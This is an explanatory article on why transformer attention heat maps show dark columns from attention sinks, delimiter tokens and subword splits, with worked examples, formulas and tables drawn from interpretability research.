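# Attention sinks, delimiter tokens and subword splits in token-by-position heat maps

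## What a token-by-position heat map shows

A token-by-position heat map shows a text with each token, the unit of text that a language model processes, coloured according to a number from inside the model. Most often the number is an attention weight, the share of attention that one position in the text gives to another. Attention is the central mechanism of the transformer, the neural network design that nearly all large language models now use. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. They inspected the attention weights of their translation models and suggested that, as a side benefit, such weights could make models easier to interpret.

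Some of the colour in a token-by-position heat map depends on the meaning of the text, but a good deal of it depends on how the transformer distributes attention and how its tokenizer splits words. That part would look much the same over a different text. The dark tokens are therefore not always the ones that mattered, though readers usually assume they are.

### Tokens, positions and layers

Before a transformer processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. Many tokens are whole words, while others are punctuation marks or parts of words, called subwords. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which is four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Another model may split it in different places or leave it whole. The tokenizer or the surrounding software may also add special tokens as markers for the model. The most common is the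 BOS token, which marks the beginning of a sequence.

A position is a token's place in the sequence. At each position the model holds a vector, which is a list of numbers. In Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,560 numbers. The model's layers update this vector one after another. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information between positions, followed by a network that works on each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that the heads in a layer work independently, each adding its own output to the vector already there.

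Each axis label names the input token at that position, but by the middle layers the vector there may hold much more than that token. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) gave Gemma-3-4B-it a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas and decoded the vectors into words at each layer. From layer 28 of 34, the vector at "Dallas" decoded to "Texas". An attention weight on "Dallas" in a late layer is therefore a weight on whatever information the vector there holds by then.

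### How a head computes its weights

A head multiplies each position's vector by three matrices learned in training, which produces three shorter vectors called the query, the key and the value. The standard analogy is a lookup in which the query is a request, the keys are addresses, and the values are the contents stored at those addresses.

To find how much position $i$ takes from position $j$, the head multiplies the query of $i$ with the key of $j$, entry by entry, and adds up the products. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key, gives a score $s_{ij}$. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

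$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l\le i}\exp(s_{il})},\qquad o_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, which the heat map shows as a colour, and $o_i$ is the head's output, a weighted average of value vectors. The scores are divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because dot products grow with the vectors' dimension $d_k$. If the entries of $q$ and $k$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. Without the division, large scores would push the softmax towards giving nearly all the weight to one position. Vaswani and colleagues used $d_k=64$, so they divided by 8.

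The causal mask limits the sums to positions up to $i$. A model that writes text one token at a time is trained to predict each next token, and if it had access to that token, it could copy it instead of learning to predict it. The mask therefore sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives those positions zero weight because $\exp(-\infty)=0$. The map of such a model fills the lower-left triangle of a square and leaves the rest blank. BERT, an older model trained to fill in missing words, has no causal mask, so its maps fill the whole square.

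The denominator of $\alpha_{ij}$ is the sum of all the numerators in the row, so the weights of a row sum to 1 for every head, position and text. A head therefore cannot reduce its total attention when nothing in the text matches its query. It can only redistribute that attention among the tokens.

The formula also distinguishes where the weight goes, which depends on the queries and keys, from what the head carries from there, which depends on the value vectors. A heat map tends to conflate the two. Zahedi and colleagues note that a token can receive a high attention weight and still contribute little if its value vector is small.

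### Rows, columns and cells

Each row represents a position that receives information, each column represents a position that supplies it, and each cell holds the attention weight between the two. Some plotting programs swap the axes, but the weights for each receiving position always sum to 1, so the sums show which axis is which. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) describe a weight as how much one word counts when the model computes the next representation of another.

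A row is a probability distribution over the tokens available to one position. In a model with a causal mask, the row labelled with a given token also contributes to the prediction of the next token. When Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop for thirteen philosophy graduate students, the participants were confused that the model makes a prediction at every position and not only at the end.

Columns have no fixed sum, and under a causal mask they can't be compared directly because early columns have more unmasked cells. For example, in an eight-token text, a head that attends equally to every available token has a weight of 1.00 in the first row, 0.50 in each of the two unmasked cells of the second row, and so on down to 0.125 in each cell of the last row. The first column sums to 2.72 and the last to 0.125, so the first token receives 34% of all the attention in the map even though the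 head has no preference for it.

### What averaging over heads and layers loses

A text produces one map for each attention head. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a single text produces 144 maps. Authors who need a single figure often average the maps.

The heads averaged in a heat map can have very different attention patterns. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) describes one head in GPT-2 small that gave nearly all its weight to the previous token and another that spread its weight about evenly over all earlier tokens. In one head of layer 9, nouns received 43% of the attention, compared with a mean of 21% over all heads. Vaswani and colleagues gave transformers several heads per layer because averaging within a single head makes it harder to attend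 to different things at different positions, and averaging over heads in a heat map mixes those separate patterns together again.

Suppose that one head of twelve gives a token an attention weight of 0.90 and the other eleven give it 0.01 each. The average is 0.084. The token would have the same colour if all twelve heads gave it 0.084, although no head would then focus on it. The averaged row sums to 1 in both cases, so a reader can't tell them apart from the plot.

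Another problem with averaging over layers is that the vectors at a position change from layer to layer, as with "Dallas" above. Averaging can also hide whole patterns. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces maps of Llama-2-7B in which the two lowest layers favour nearby tokens and the layers above them favour the first token. Many more layers favour the first token, so the mean mostly shows that pattern. Vig and Belinkov instead used a grid of thumbnails, one per head, which loses legible labels but keeps the shapes.

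### Other maps with the same layout

Heat maps also show several other quantities, so two figures that look alike may show unrelated things. Some of these maps put tokens on one axis and layers on the other.

- An attribution map colours each input token by an estimate of its influence on the output. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), for instance, splits a head's direct effect on the output scores into one part per source token.
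- An activation patching map shows how far the output moves when the experimenter replaces the vector at one position and layer with the vector from a run on a different text.
- A decoded-word map prints in each cell the word that the vector there comes closest to, and colours the cell by that word's probability or rank.
- A feature-activation map colours each token by how strongly the model's internal representation of one concept is active there; Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found representations of this kind for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

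Only the attention map has rows that must sum to 1, so in the other maps a pale row can mean that little is happening.

### An example row

The following row is invented for illustration. It shows one head's attention weights from the last token, "fraud", in the text "The minister resigned, citing fraud". A BOS token precedes the text, and the tokenizer splits "resigned" into two tokens.

| Token | BOS | The | minister | resign | ed | , | citing | fraud |
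|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

In this heat map, the BOS cell is very dark, the comma is the next darkest, and every other cell is pale. The map shows one row of one attention head, which is too little to conclude that the model focuses on the start and the comma. Even saying that this head focuses on them would be wrong, because three regularities of transformer attention together produce this pattern.

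Attention collects on the first token. A token that receives a very large share of attention, out of proportion to its meaning, is called an attention sink. In GPT-2 small, Vig and Belinkov found that 57% of attention went to the first token on average, and over 97% in some heads. They judged this attention uninformative, called it "null attention" and excluded it from their analysis. Su and colleagues describe the same pattern in later language models as a vertical stripe at the start of the sequence that persists across texts. Some recent designs, such as Qwen3-Next, include components that weaken it. The 0.70 on BOS is what one would expect from many heads on almost any sentence.

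Separators and punctuation also draw more attention than their meaning would suggest. BERT's inputs contain a special token, SEP, between stretches of text, and Clark and colleagues found that over half the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to it. Their segments had 128 tokens, two of them SEP, so an even division would have given the two SEPs 1/64 of the attention together. Heads in BERT's deepest layers favoured full stops and commas instead. Su and colleagues report that sinks in more recent models appear on full stops and newlines as well as on the first token. The comma's 0.08 in the invented row is a modest case. It is below the even share of 0.125 for eight tokens, and stands out only because BOS receives 0.70, so the other seven tokens average about 0.043 each.

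When a tokenizer splits a word, the word's attention weight is divided among the pieces. "Resign" has 0.04 and "ed" has 0.05, so each looks paler than the comma, but their sum of 0.09 is greater than the comma's weight. If the figure showed "resigned" as one cell with the summed weight, the verb would be the most prominent token after BOS. Summing the weights changes only the display; a model whose tokenizer kept the word whole would compute different weights. Clark and colleagues found that about 8% of the words in their English data were split in this way.

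The softmax also exaggerates the contrast. BOS gets 35 times the weight of "The", but their scores before the softmax differ by only 3.6, the natural logarithm of 35.

### Why it matters to someone checking a model

Suppose a reviewer has only this figure to judge whether a model that assesses news items is using the accusation in the sentence. In the row for "fraud", the cell for "fraud" itself is at 0.02, which shows only that this head copies little from that position back to itself. The vector there already carries the word, and the head's output is added to it, so the model may still be using the accusation. A reviewer who clears the model of using it, or who reports that punctuation distracts the model, is relying on features that the map for the next sentence would probably share. Safety researchers are starting to use maps over positions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global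 Workspace in Language Models* used grids of decoded words to look for signs of deception and awareness of being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many of the people who will have to judge such figures are new to them. Ten of the thirteen students in the workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran described themselves as slightly or not at all familiar with heat maps.

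## Why attention collects on the first token

Attention collects on the first token because a head can put most of its weight there while adding almost nothing to the other tokens' vectors. This pattern develops during training and isn't designed into the model. Researchers largely agree on how it works in a trained model but disagree about why training leads to it.

### How a head does nothing

Many attention heads have a narrow task. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe. At most positions the previous token is something else, so the head has no relevant information to pass on, but its attention weights must still sum to 1.

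If the head spread its weight evenly over 100 tokens, each token would get 0.01. The head would then add the average of all 100 value vectors to the vector at the current position, even though that average has nothing to do with apostrophes. If the head gave all its weight to one ordinary word, it would add that word's value vector instead. The reliable way to add almost nothing is to put the weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero.

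The apostrophe head attends to BOS when there is no apostrophe, and sharply to the apostrophe after one appears. In the test sentence, BOS has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. Barbero and colleagues compare the head to an if-else statement in a program and call its behavior without an apostrophe an approximate "no-op", the programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. A head in the no-op state on a given text is dormant on that text, but it may be active on another.

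A head that gives most of its attention to BOS can add very little. Suppose the value vector of BOS has length 0.1 and every other value vector has length 1. If the head gives BOS a weight of 0.98 and the remaining tokens a total of 0.02, its output has length at most 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 1, or about 0.12. If the 0.98 went to an ordinary word instead, the length could be close to 1. In a heat map of attention weights, the row with the darkest cell may therefore be the one where the head adds least.

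### Why the first position

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named the attention sink in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They attributed its location to the causal mask, which leaves the first token available in every row of the map.

The first token's content hardly matters. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens of a text with line breaks, Llama-2 models still attended heavily to the line breaks. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, gave LLaMA3-8B sequences of random tokens. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 0.3 of its attention on average. On random tokens, 91% of heads had a sink, compared with 99% on natural text.

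Training can also move the sink away from the first token. Gu and colleagues trained a series of small models, each with about 60 million parameters, and varied one thing at a time. When they drew the first two tokens of every training sequence at random, the sink shifted to the second token. When they put one fixed token in the second or third position of every sequence, the sink formed on that token.

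### How the model marks the first position

A transformer applies the same learned matrices at every position, so it needs some signal to distinguish the first. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, traced that signal to the causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is 1 and each head's output there is the token's own value vector. At every other position the output is an average of several value vectors, and an average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors themselves.

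Peng and colleagues give a simplified formula for this. Assume that all value vectors have length 1 and the same cosine $\rho$ with a shared direction, and that they are otherwise random. The expected squared length of the head's output at position $i$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert o_i\rVert^2=\rho^2+(1-\rho^2)\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}^2$$

At the first position the sum of squared weights is 1, so the expected squared length is also 1. When the weights are spread evenly over 16 tokens, the sum is 1/16, and for $\rho=0.5$ the expected squared length falls to about 0.30. The difference is smaller in real models but goes in the same direction. In Llama-3.1-8B without a BOS token, the attention output of the lowest layer has an average length of 0.87 at the first position, 0.66 eight tokens later and 0.59 at the end of the texts.

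The feed-forward network, the part of each layer that works on one position at a time, then amplifies this difference. This produces a massive activation, a coordinate of the token's vector that is far larger than the rest. In GPT-2 small, whose vectors have 768 coordinates, coordinate 447 reaches about 3,000 at the first position, while values at later positions are typically about a hundred times smaller. The feed-forward network in layer 2 produces most of the increase.

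Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found an equally abrupt increase at layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, a model that has no BOS token. Before the feed-forward network, a normalisation step rescales each token's vector and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. At layer 7 the first token's vector is unusually concentrated in the coordinates with the largest factors, so it leaves this step larger than the other tokens' vectors, and the feed-forward network enlarges it much further. Because layers only add to the vector, the massive activation persists in later layers. Shi and colleagues report a single such layer in several model families, although in Gemma-2-2B the activation seems to build up gradually across layers.

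The two papers are compatible. Peng and colleagues explain mainly how the model detects the first position, and Shi and colleagues explain how it amplifies the vector there. In Llama models both steps happen within the first two layers, while in Qwen3-4B the amplification comes later. Peng and colleagues also cite an experiment that supports the role of the mask, in which Li and colleagues (2026) blocked a token in the middle of a text from attending to anything before it, and that token became a sink as well. Enlarging a token's vector did not turn it into a sink, so the vector's size alone does not explain the sink.

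Once the massive activation is in place, the first token's vector retains little information about which token it represents. Shi and colleagues compared first-token vectors across inputs from different tasks and found that they pointed in nearly the same direction whatever the token was. In a heat map for a middle layer, the colour of a first column labelled "Paris" therefore probably has little to do with the word "Paris".

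### How a large vector produces a small value vector

Gu and colleagues found that in LLaMA3-8B, the first token's key and value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, even though the vector they are computed from is very large. A head works on a normalised copy of each vector, so the overall length cancels out. In the first token's copy, the few massive coordinates dominate and the others are close to zero. The head's learned matrices turn this copy into a short key and a short value vector.

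The short key still gets a high score because the score also depends on the angle $\theta$ between query and key:

$$q_i\cdot k_j=\lVert q_i\rVert\,\lVert k_j\rVert\cos\theta_{ij}$$

For example, if a query has length 10, a first key of length 4 with a cosine of 0.8 gives a dot product of 32, and an ordinary key of length 12 with a cosine of 0.1 gives 12. Dividing by 8 gives scores of 4.0 and 1.5. The softmax then gives the first token about 12 times the weight of the other, even though its key is only a third as long.

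GPT-2 small has the same pattern. In its middle layers, the key and value vectors at the first position are much shorter than those elsewhere. From about layer 4 upwards, coordinate 447 gives the first key a direction that nearly all queries point towards, while the keys of later tokens mostly point away from it. Slightly increasing that coordinate just after normalisation raises attention to the first token in 99.9% of head-position combinations in layers 4 to 11. One key can match so many queries partly because the vectors at different positions are similar, often with cosine similarities above 0.5.

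### What removing the BOS token changes

If the mask marks the first position, a sink should form there even without a BOS token. Peng and colleagues tested this by removing BOS and measuring the share of heads with a sink on the first position, using the same 0.3 threshold. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share across all layers fell only from 94% to 89%. Nearly all of the drop was in the two lowest layers. Above them, the share was 95% with or without BOS.

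Mistral-7B-v0.3's share, by contrast, fell from 87% to 2%. Peng and colleagues attribute this to sliding-window attention, in which each position can attend only to a limited number of recent tokens. The first token drops out of range in long training texts, so on their account the model learns to rely on the BOS token's embedding and never learns to detect the first position.

Another possible explanation is that Mistral depends on BOS because of how its developers used it in training. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters and varied how they used BOS. When BOS was always the first token in training, removing it afterwards cut the share of heads with a sink from 91% to 0.05%. When the training data had no separate BOS token, 65% of heads formed a sink on whatever token came first. Gu and colleagues also found sinks on the first token in small models that they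 trained with a sliding window, so the window alone probably does not explain Mistral's dependence on BOS.

A heat map's appearance depends on whether the software added a BOS token. Without one, the dark stripe in a Llama model moves to the first word of the text, where a reader can easily mistake it for evidence that the word is important. In a model like Mistral, the stripe largely disappears, but the model is then processing a kind of input that was rare in its training. When Barbero and colleagues removed a BOS token that had always been present in training, their models predicted text far worse, with the loss rising from 2.69 to 7.56.

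### Softmax as the cause

Gu and colleagues argue that sinks are at least partly a by-product of the softmax, because it forces each row to sum to 1. To test this, they replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others, so a head's weights can all be close to zero.

| Attention in the 60-million-parameter models | Heads with a sink on the first token | Validation loss |
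|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid, weights not forced to sum to 1 | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, weights divided by their sum | 30.24% | 3.74 |

The third row makes the result convincing because the sinks returned when Gu and colleagues divided the sigmoid weights by their sum. The sigmoid removed the sinks only when the weights could have any sum. Without the division, the sigmoid also worked in models with 1 billion parameters, where the share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to 2.5%, the massive activations disappeared, and the loss was slightly worse, at 3.10 instead of 3.07. The sink figures for the sigmoid models are somewhat indirect, because Gu and colleagues had to rescale the weights to sum to 1 to compare the models.

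In a second experiment, Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra learned key that belonged to no token, with a value vector fixed at zero. The sink moved entirely from the first token to this extra key, and the loss was 3.72. When they replaced the zero vector with a sufficiently long fixed vector, the sink moved back to the first token. The heads therefore needed a sink that could take surplus weight while adding little to the output.

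*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a proof for an artificial task built around a trigger token. To achieve a low loss on this task, a softmax model must form a strong sink at the non-trigger positions. In experiments with single-layer models, the softmax version put nearly all its weight on the first token at those positions. A version with ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to 1, reached comparable accuracy with almost no weight on the first token. The proof is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it covers a task much less varied than natural text.

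### Protection against over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues argue that having so many dormant heads is useful to a model because attention sinks limit what they call over-mixing. Attention mixes information between positions, and a deep model does this many times. With enough mixing, the vectors at different positions become too similar, and the model loses the distinctions between tokens.

Their argument rests on a proven upper limit on how much a small change to token $i$ can affect the final vector of a later token $j$. To calculate the limit, they multiply the attention weights along each path through the layers from $i$ to $j$ and add up the products, with an allowance for the part of the vector that each layer leaves in place. When the sink takes 0.90 of each row, only 0.10 remains for all the other tokens, so the products shrink quickly. The weight on the sink carries no change from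 $i$, because the first position receives nothing from later tokens.

Barbero and colleagues tested this in Gemma 7B by replacing a single word, for example "greatest" with "best", and measuring how much the vectors changed at every layer and position. The change spread much further without BOS than with it. This fits the argument, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because removing BOS can also damage a model that always had it in training, and that damage might make the model more sensitive.

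If the argument is right, models trained on longer texts should also have more sinks. Barbero and colleagues trained models on the same total number of tokens with contexts from 128 to 2,048 tokens. Sinks were almost absent at 128 and became more common as the context grew, while the losses stayed similar. Larger models should have more sinks too, and in the Llama 3.1 family the largest model did have more than the smallest. Another possible explanation for that difference is that larger models have more specialised heads, most of which are not needed for a given text.

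The over-mixing account explains why it is useful for a head to be dormant, and the softmax account explains why a dormant head needs a sink. The two conflict only over Barbero and colleagues' stronger claim that sinks are necessary for learning over long contexts. The sigmoid models had no sinks and learned about as well, presumably because their heads could limit mixing by lowering all their weights. But Gu and colleagues trained their small models on contexts of only 2,048 tokens, so sinks might still be necessary for much longer texts.

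Peng and colleagues' training runs support the same conclusion. They compared an ordinary model with about 1 billion parameters to two others. One had gates on its attention outputs, which let a head switch itself off directly, and the other had a structure that forced a sink at the first position. The gated model had almost no sinks and the forced model had many, but at the same learning rate both scored about two percentage points higher than the ordinary model across six benchmarks. Giving heads a good way to switch off seems to matter more than whether they use a sink to do it.

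### A reference point or a store of information

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) argue in *What are you sinking?* that sinks provide the fixed reference points a transformer needs to locate its other vectors, as a map needs an origin. They reject the idea that sinks are an artefact of the architecture. They distinguish models with one reference point at the start of the text, such as Llama, from models with several, such as Qwen 2.5, and models with one at each end, such as BERT. They link these types to how each model encodes positions.

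Much of their evidence is correlational. The models they compare differ in training data and other design choices as well as position encoding, and some of the contrasts are small. For example, they count an average of 1.23 reference tokens in Qwen2.5-7B and 1.00 in Llama-3.2-3B. In Qwen2.5-7B, the heads that specialise in a single token most often attend to the comma, but there are only seven such heads, compared with 120 in Llama-3.2-3B.

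Llama models use rotary position encoding, which turns each query and key through an angle proportional to its position. Ruscio and colleagues argue that these models favour the first token because its angle is zero. But the rotation affects an attention score only through the difference between the query's angle and the key's, so shifting every position by the same amount would leave all the scores unchanged. A zero angle therefore gives no advantage by itself. Gu and colleagues also found sinks with all six position schemes they tried, including a model with no explicit position encoding.

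If heads needed a reference vector from the sink, Gu and colleagues' model should have performed worse when the sink was an extra key with its value vector fixed at zero, but it did not. The sink's key could still serve as a fixed direction against which queries vary, and this weaker version of the geometric account is compatible with the other accounts. Ruscio and colleagues attribute the reference points to the requirement that the attention weights sum to 1.

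*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes another interpretation, in which the model stores information at a sink and retrieves it later. This is very unlikely to be true of the first token in a model with a causal mask, because the first position has nothing to store except its own token. A sink later in the text could store information about the tokens before it.

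### Why evicting the first tokens ruins the output

Xiao and colleagues showed that deleting the first token is not safe, even though it adds so little. A model that writes a long text normally stores the key and value vectors of all earlier tokens, so the store grows with every new token. An obvious way to save memory is to keep only the most recent vectors. Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens with a store of 1,024 tokens and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing from.

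| Tokens in the store | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The most recent 1,024 | 5,158 |
| The first 4 and the most recent 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and the most recent 1,020 | 5.60 |

Keeping the first four tokens in the store was enough to turn a useless model into a working one, and replacing them with four line breaks worked nearly as well, so the loss of content can't explain the failure. The model fails because the first token's score is part of the softmax denominator. When the token leaves the store, its term leaves the denominator, and every other weight in the row increases.

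In the row from the sentence about the minister, removing BOS takes away 0.70 of the attention weight and leaves weights that sum to 0.30. The softmax makes these sum to 1 again, which multiplies each of them by 1/0.30, or about 3.3.

| Token | Weight with BOS | Weight after eviction |
|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0.70 | – |
| The | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| minister | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| resign | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| ed | 0.05 | 0.17 |
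| , | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| citing | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| fraud | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Suppose again that the value vector of BOS has length 0.1 and the others length 1. BOS then contributes only 0.07 to the output, and the other tokens together contribute at most 0.30. Evicting BOS scales up their weights by a factor of 3.3, so they can contribute up to 1.00. Deleting BOS's small contribution of 0.07 can thus add as much as 0.70 of unwanted material. In a head that gives BOS 0.97 of the attention, the factor is 33. This happens in many heads at once, and each layer passes its errors to the next.

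The oldest token left in the store does not take over as the sink. The model computed its key and value vectors while earlier tokens were still present, so that token never had the unmixed attention output that marks the first position. Xiao and colleagues also tested a slower method that works well, which recomputes everything from the recent tokens alone. With this method, the oldest remaining token is the first one the model processes, which fits Peng and colleagues' account of how a sink forms.

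Evicting the first tokens harms some models more than others. With a cache of 2,048 tokens, it raised the perplexity of Falcon-7B only from about 12 to 18, but that of MPT-7B from 15 to 460. Llama-2-7B needed about four initial tokens to recover fully, as its perplexity was 11.9 with one and 9.6 with four. Xiao and colleagues suggest that models spread the sink over several early tokens when their training sequences do not all begin with the same one. A heat map of such a model can have several dark columns at its left edge.

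## Measuring how much of a map the sinks take up

Adding up the columns of an attention map should come before reading its labels. If one column holds half the weight, the other columns only show how the head divides the remaining half. Researchers measure sinks in several ways, and a head can have a sink by one measure but not by another.

### Measuring a column

The table shows an invented head on a five-token text, with a causal mask. Each row gives one receiving token's weights, which sum to 1.

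| | BOS | The | minister | left | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 1.00 | | | | |
| The | 0.70 | 0.30 | | | |
| minister | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | | |
| left | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | |
| . | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Column sum | 2.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The simplest measure divides each column sum by the number of rows in the map. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) calls this column mass. It gives BOS 0.56, "The" 0.14 and "left" 0.10. This understates how strongly "left" is attended to, because only two of the five rows can attend to it.

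Gu and colleagues divide by the number of rows that can see the column. For column $k$ in a text of $T$ tokens, the corrected average is

$$a_k=\frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T}\alpha_{ik}$$

"Left" now has 0.25 and "The" has 0.175, so their order is reversed. The correction makes columns comparable, but it is unreliable at the right edge of the map, where the value for the full stop depends on a single cell.

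For the first column, both measures include the first row, where BOS can only attend to itself. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* leaves that row out and defines the sink mass as the column's average over the remaining rows. In the example, it is (0.70 + 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.30) / 4, or 0.45. For a whole model, the paper averages the sink mass over all heads and softmax layers. It also reports the worst layer, which the average can hide.

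Whether 0.45 is a lot depends on what a head without preferences would give. Such a head gives the first token 1/2 in the second row, 1/3 in the third and so on, so its sink mass is

$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\frac{1}{i}$$

For five tokens the even share is 0.32, so the invented head gives BOS only 1.4 times that. The same paper uses $1/T$ as the even share, which ignores the causal mask, so it describes a sink mass of 0.5 at 160 tokens as roughly eighty times the even share. With the mask, the even share is 0.029 and the ratio is about 17.

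### Thresholds and text length

Gu and colleagues describe a whole model with one number, the count of heads whose corrected average for the first token exceeds a threshold, usually 0.3. The survey by Su and colleagues counts a token as a sink if its column sum exceeds the mean column sum by a large factor, and cites a factor of 1,000 from earlier work. Because every row sums to 1, the mean column sum is 1, and no column sum can exceed the number of rows. With a factor of 1,000, a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer can't have a sink, however dark its first column is.

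Suppose that the text about the minister continues and that the head gives BOS 0.25 in every further row.

| Tokens in the text | Corrected average for BOS | Sink mass | Sink mass of an even head | Column sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 6.6 |
| 64 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 17.6 |
| 4,096 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.002 | 1,026 |

With the 0.3 threshold, this head has a sink in texts of up to 30 tokens and none in longer ones. With the factor of 1,000, it has no sink until the text reaches 3,994 tokens. The two tests give opposite results at both ends of the table, even though the head treats every new position alike. The comparison with an even head is more informative, since the ratio rises from 1.4 at five tokens to about 130 at 4,096.

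Gu and colleagues found a similar drift in GPT2-XL, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. The share of heads with a sink tended to fall as texts got longer, more clearly at higher thresholds. They know of no principled way to choose the threshold, but chose 0.3 because it is strict and fairly insensitive to length. They compare models only at a fixed length, such as 64 tokens.

Their test is therefore unsuitable for the short sentences in most published heat maps, because an even head passes the 0.3 threshold on any text of fewer than ten tokens. For a figure of that size, it is better to report the sink mass, the number of tokens and the even value together.

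### How large sinks are

Gu and colleagues measured four open models on natural text, random tokens and a single repeated token. The table gives the percentage of heads with a sink on the first token.

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0 | 70.3 | 62.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5 | 90.1 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0 | 91.2 | 0.0 |

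The subject of the text made almost no difference across 17 kinds of data, so readers can't infer anything about the text in the figure from a sink of ordinary size. Chat training barely changed the share in the Llama models but lowered it from 97.5% to 88.3% in Mistral-7B. Even Pythia-14M, with 14 million parameters, had sinks.

These are percentages of heads, but papers often quote them next to percentages of attention. If every head in a model put 31% of its attention on the first token, 100% of the heads would have a sink, but the first token would receive only 31% of the attention.

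In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much attention the first token received in a model with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are used for any one token. The first token received 46.7% of the attention on average across layers and 83% in layer 21, so a map of that layer has only 17% left for the rest of the text.

### Gates

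Qiu and colleagues built that model to compare it with versions that had a gate, a small learned component that can switch a head's output off. The gate multiplies each entry of the output $o_i$ by a number between 0 and 1, which it computes from the vector $x_i$ at the receiving position:

$$\tilde{o}_i=o_i\odot\sigma(x_iW_g)$$

Here $W_g$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. If the gate is close to 0, the head adds almost nothing regardless of where it attends, so it can be dormant without attending to a token with a small value vector.

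The gate acts after the softmax, so it can't directly change the weights in its own layer's map. But as Kim and colleagues point out, it is present throughout training, where it affects what the heads learn. Models trained with a good gate mostly don't learn to attend to the first token.

Qiu and colleagues tried several kinds of gate. The last column gives the largest activation in each layer's output, averaged over layers.

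| Gate | Average gate value | Attention on first token | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| On the output, separate for each head and entry | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 |
| On the output, one number per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 |
| On the value vectors | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 |
| On the output, the same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 |
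| On the output, never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 |

The gate that never goes below 0.5 is the most informative comparison. It has the same place and nearly the same form as the best gate, but it can't close, and it left the sink almost intact. A gate on the value vectors can close, but it depends on the token that supplies information, so it can't turn a head off at one receiving position and leave it on at another. Qiu and colleagues write that this gate and the shared one do not reduce attention to the first token, but in their figures that attention fell by more than a third. Both gates also reduced the massive activations far more than the sink, which suggests that a sink doesn't need activations of the usual size.

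A gated model's map is easier to read in one way, because the sink column no longer takes half the weight from the words. In layer 21, the first token's share fell from 83% to 4%. But the map doesn't show the gate, so a weight of 0.60 on "minister" looks the same whether the gate then multiplies the output by 0.9 or by 0.05. In the final layer, the gate also made the model attend more to individual tokens within the text, so some columns became darker.

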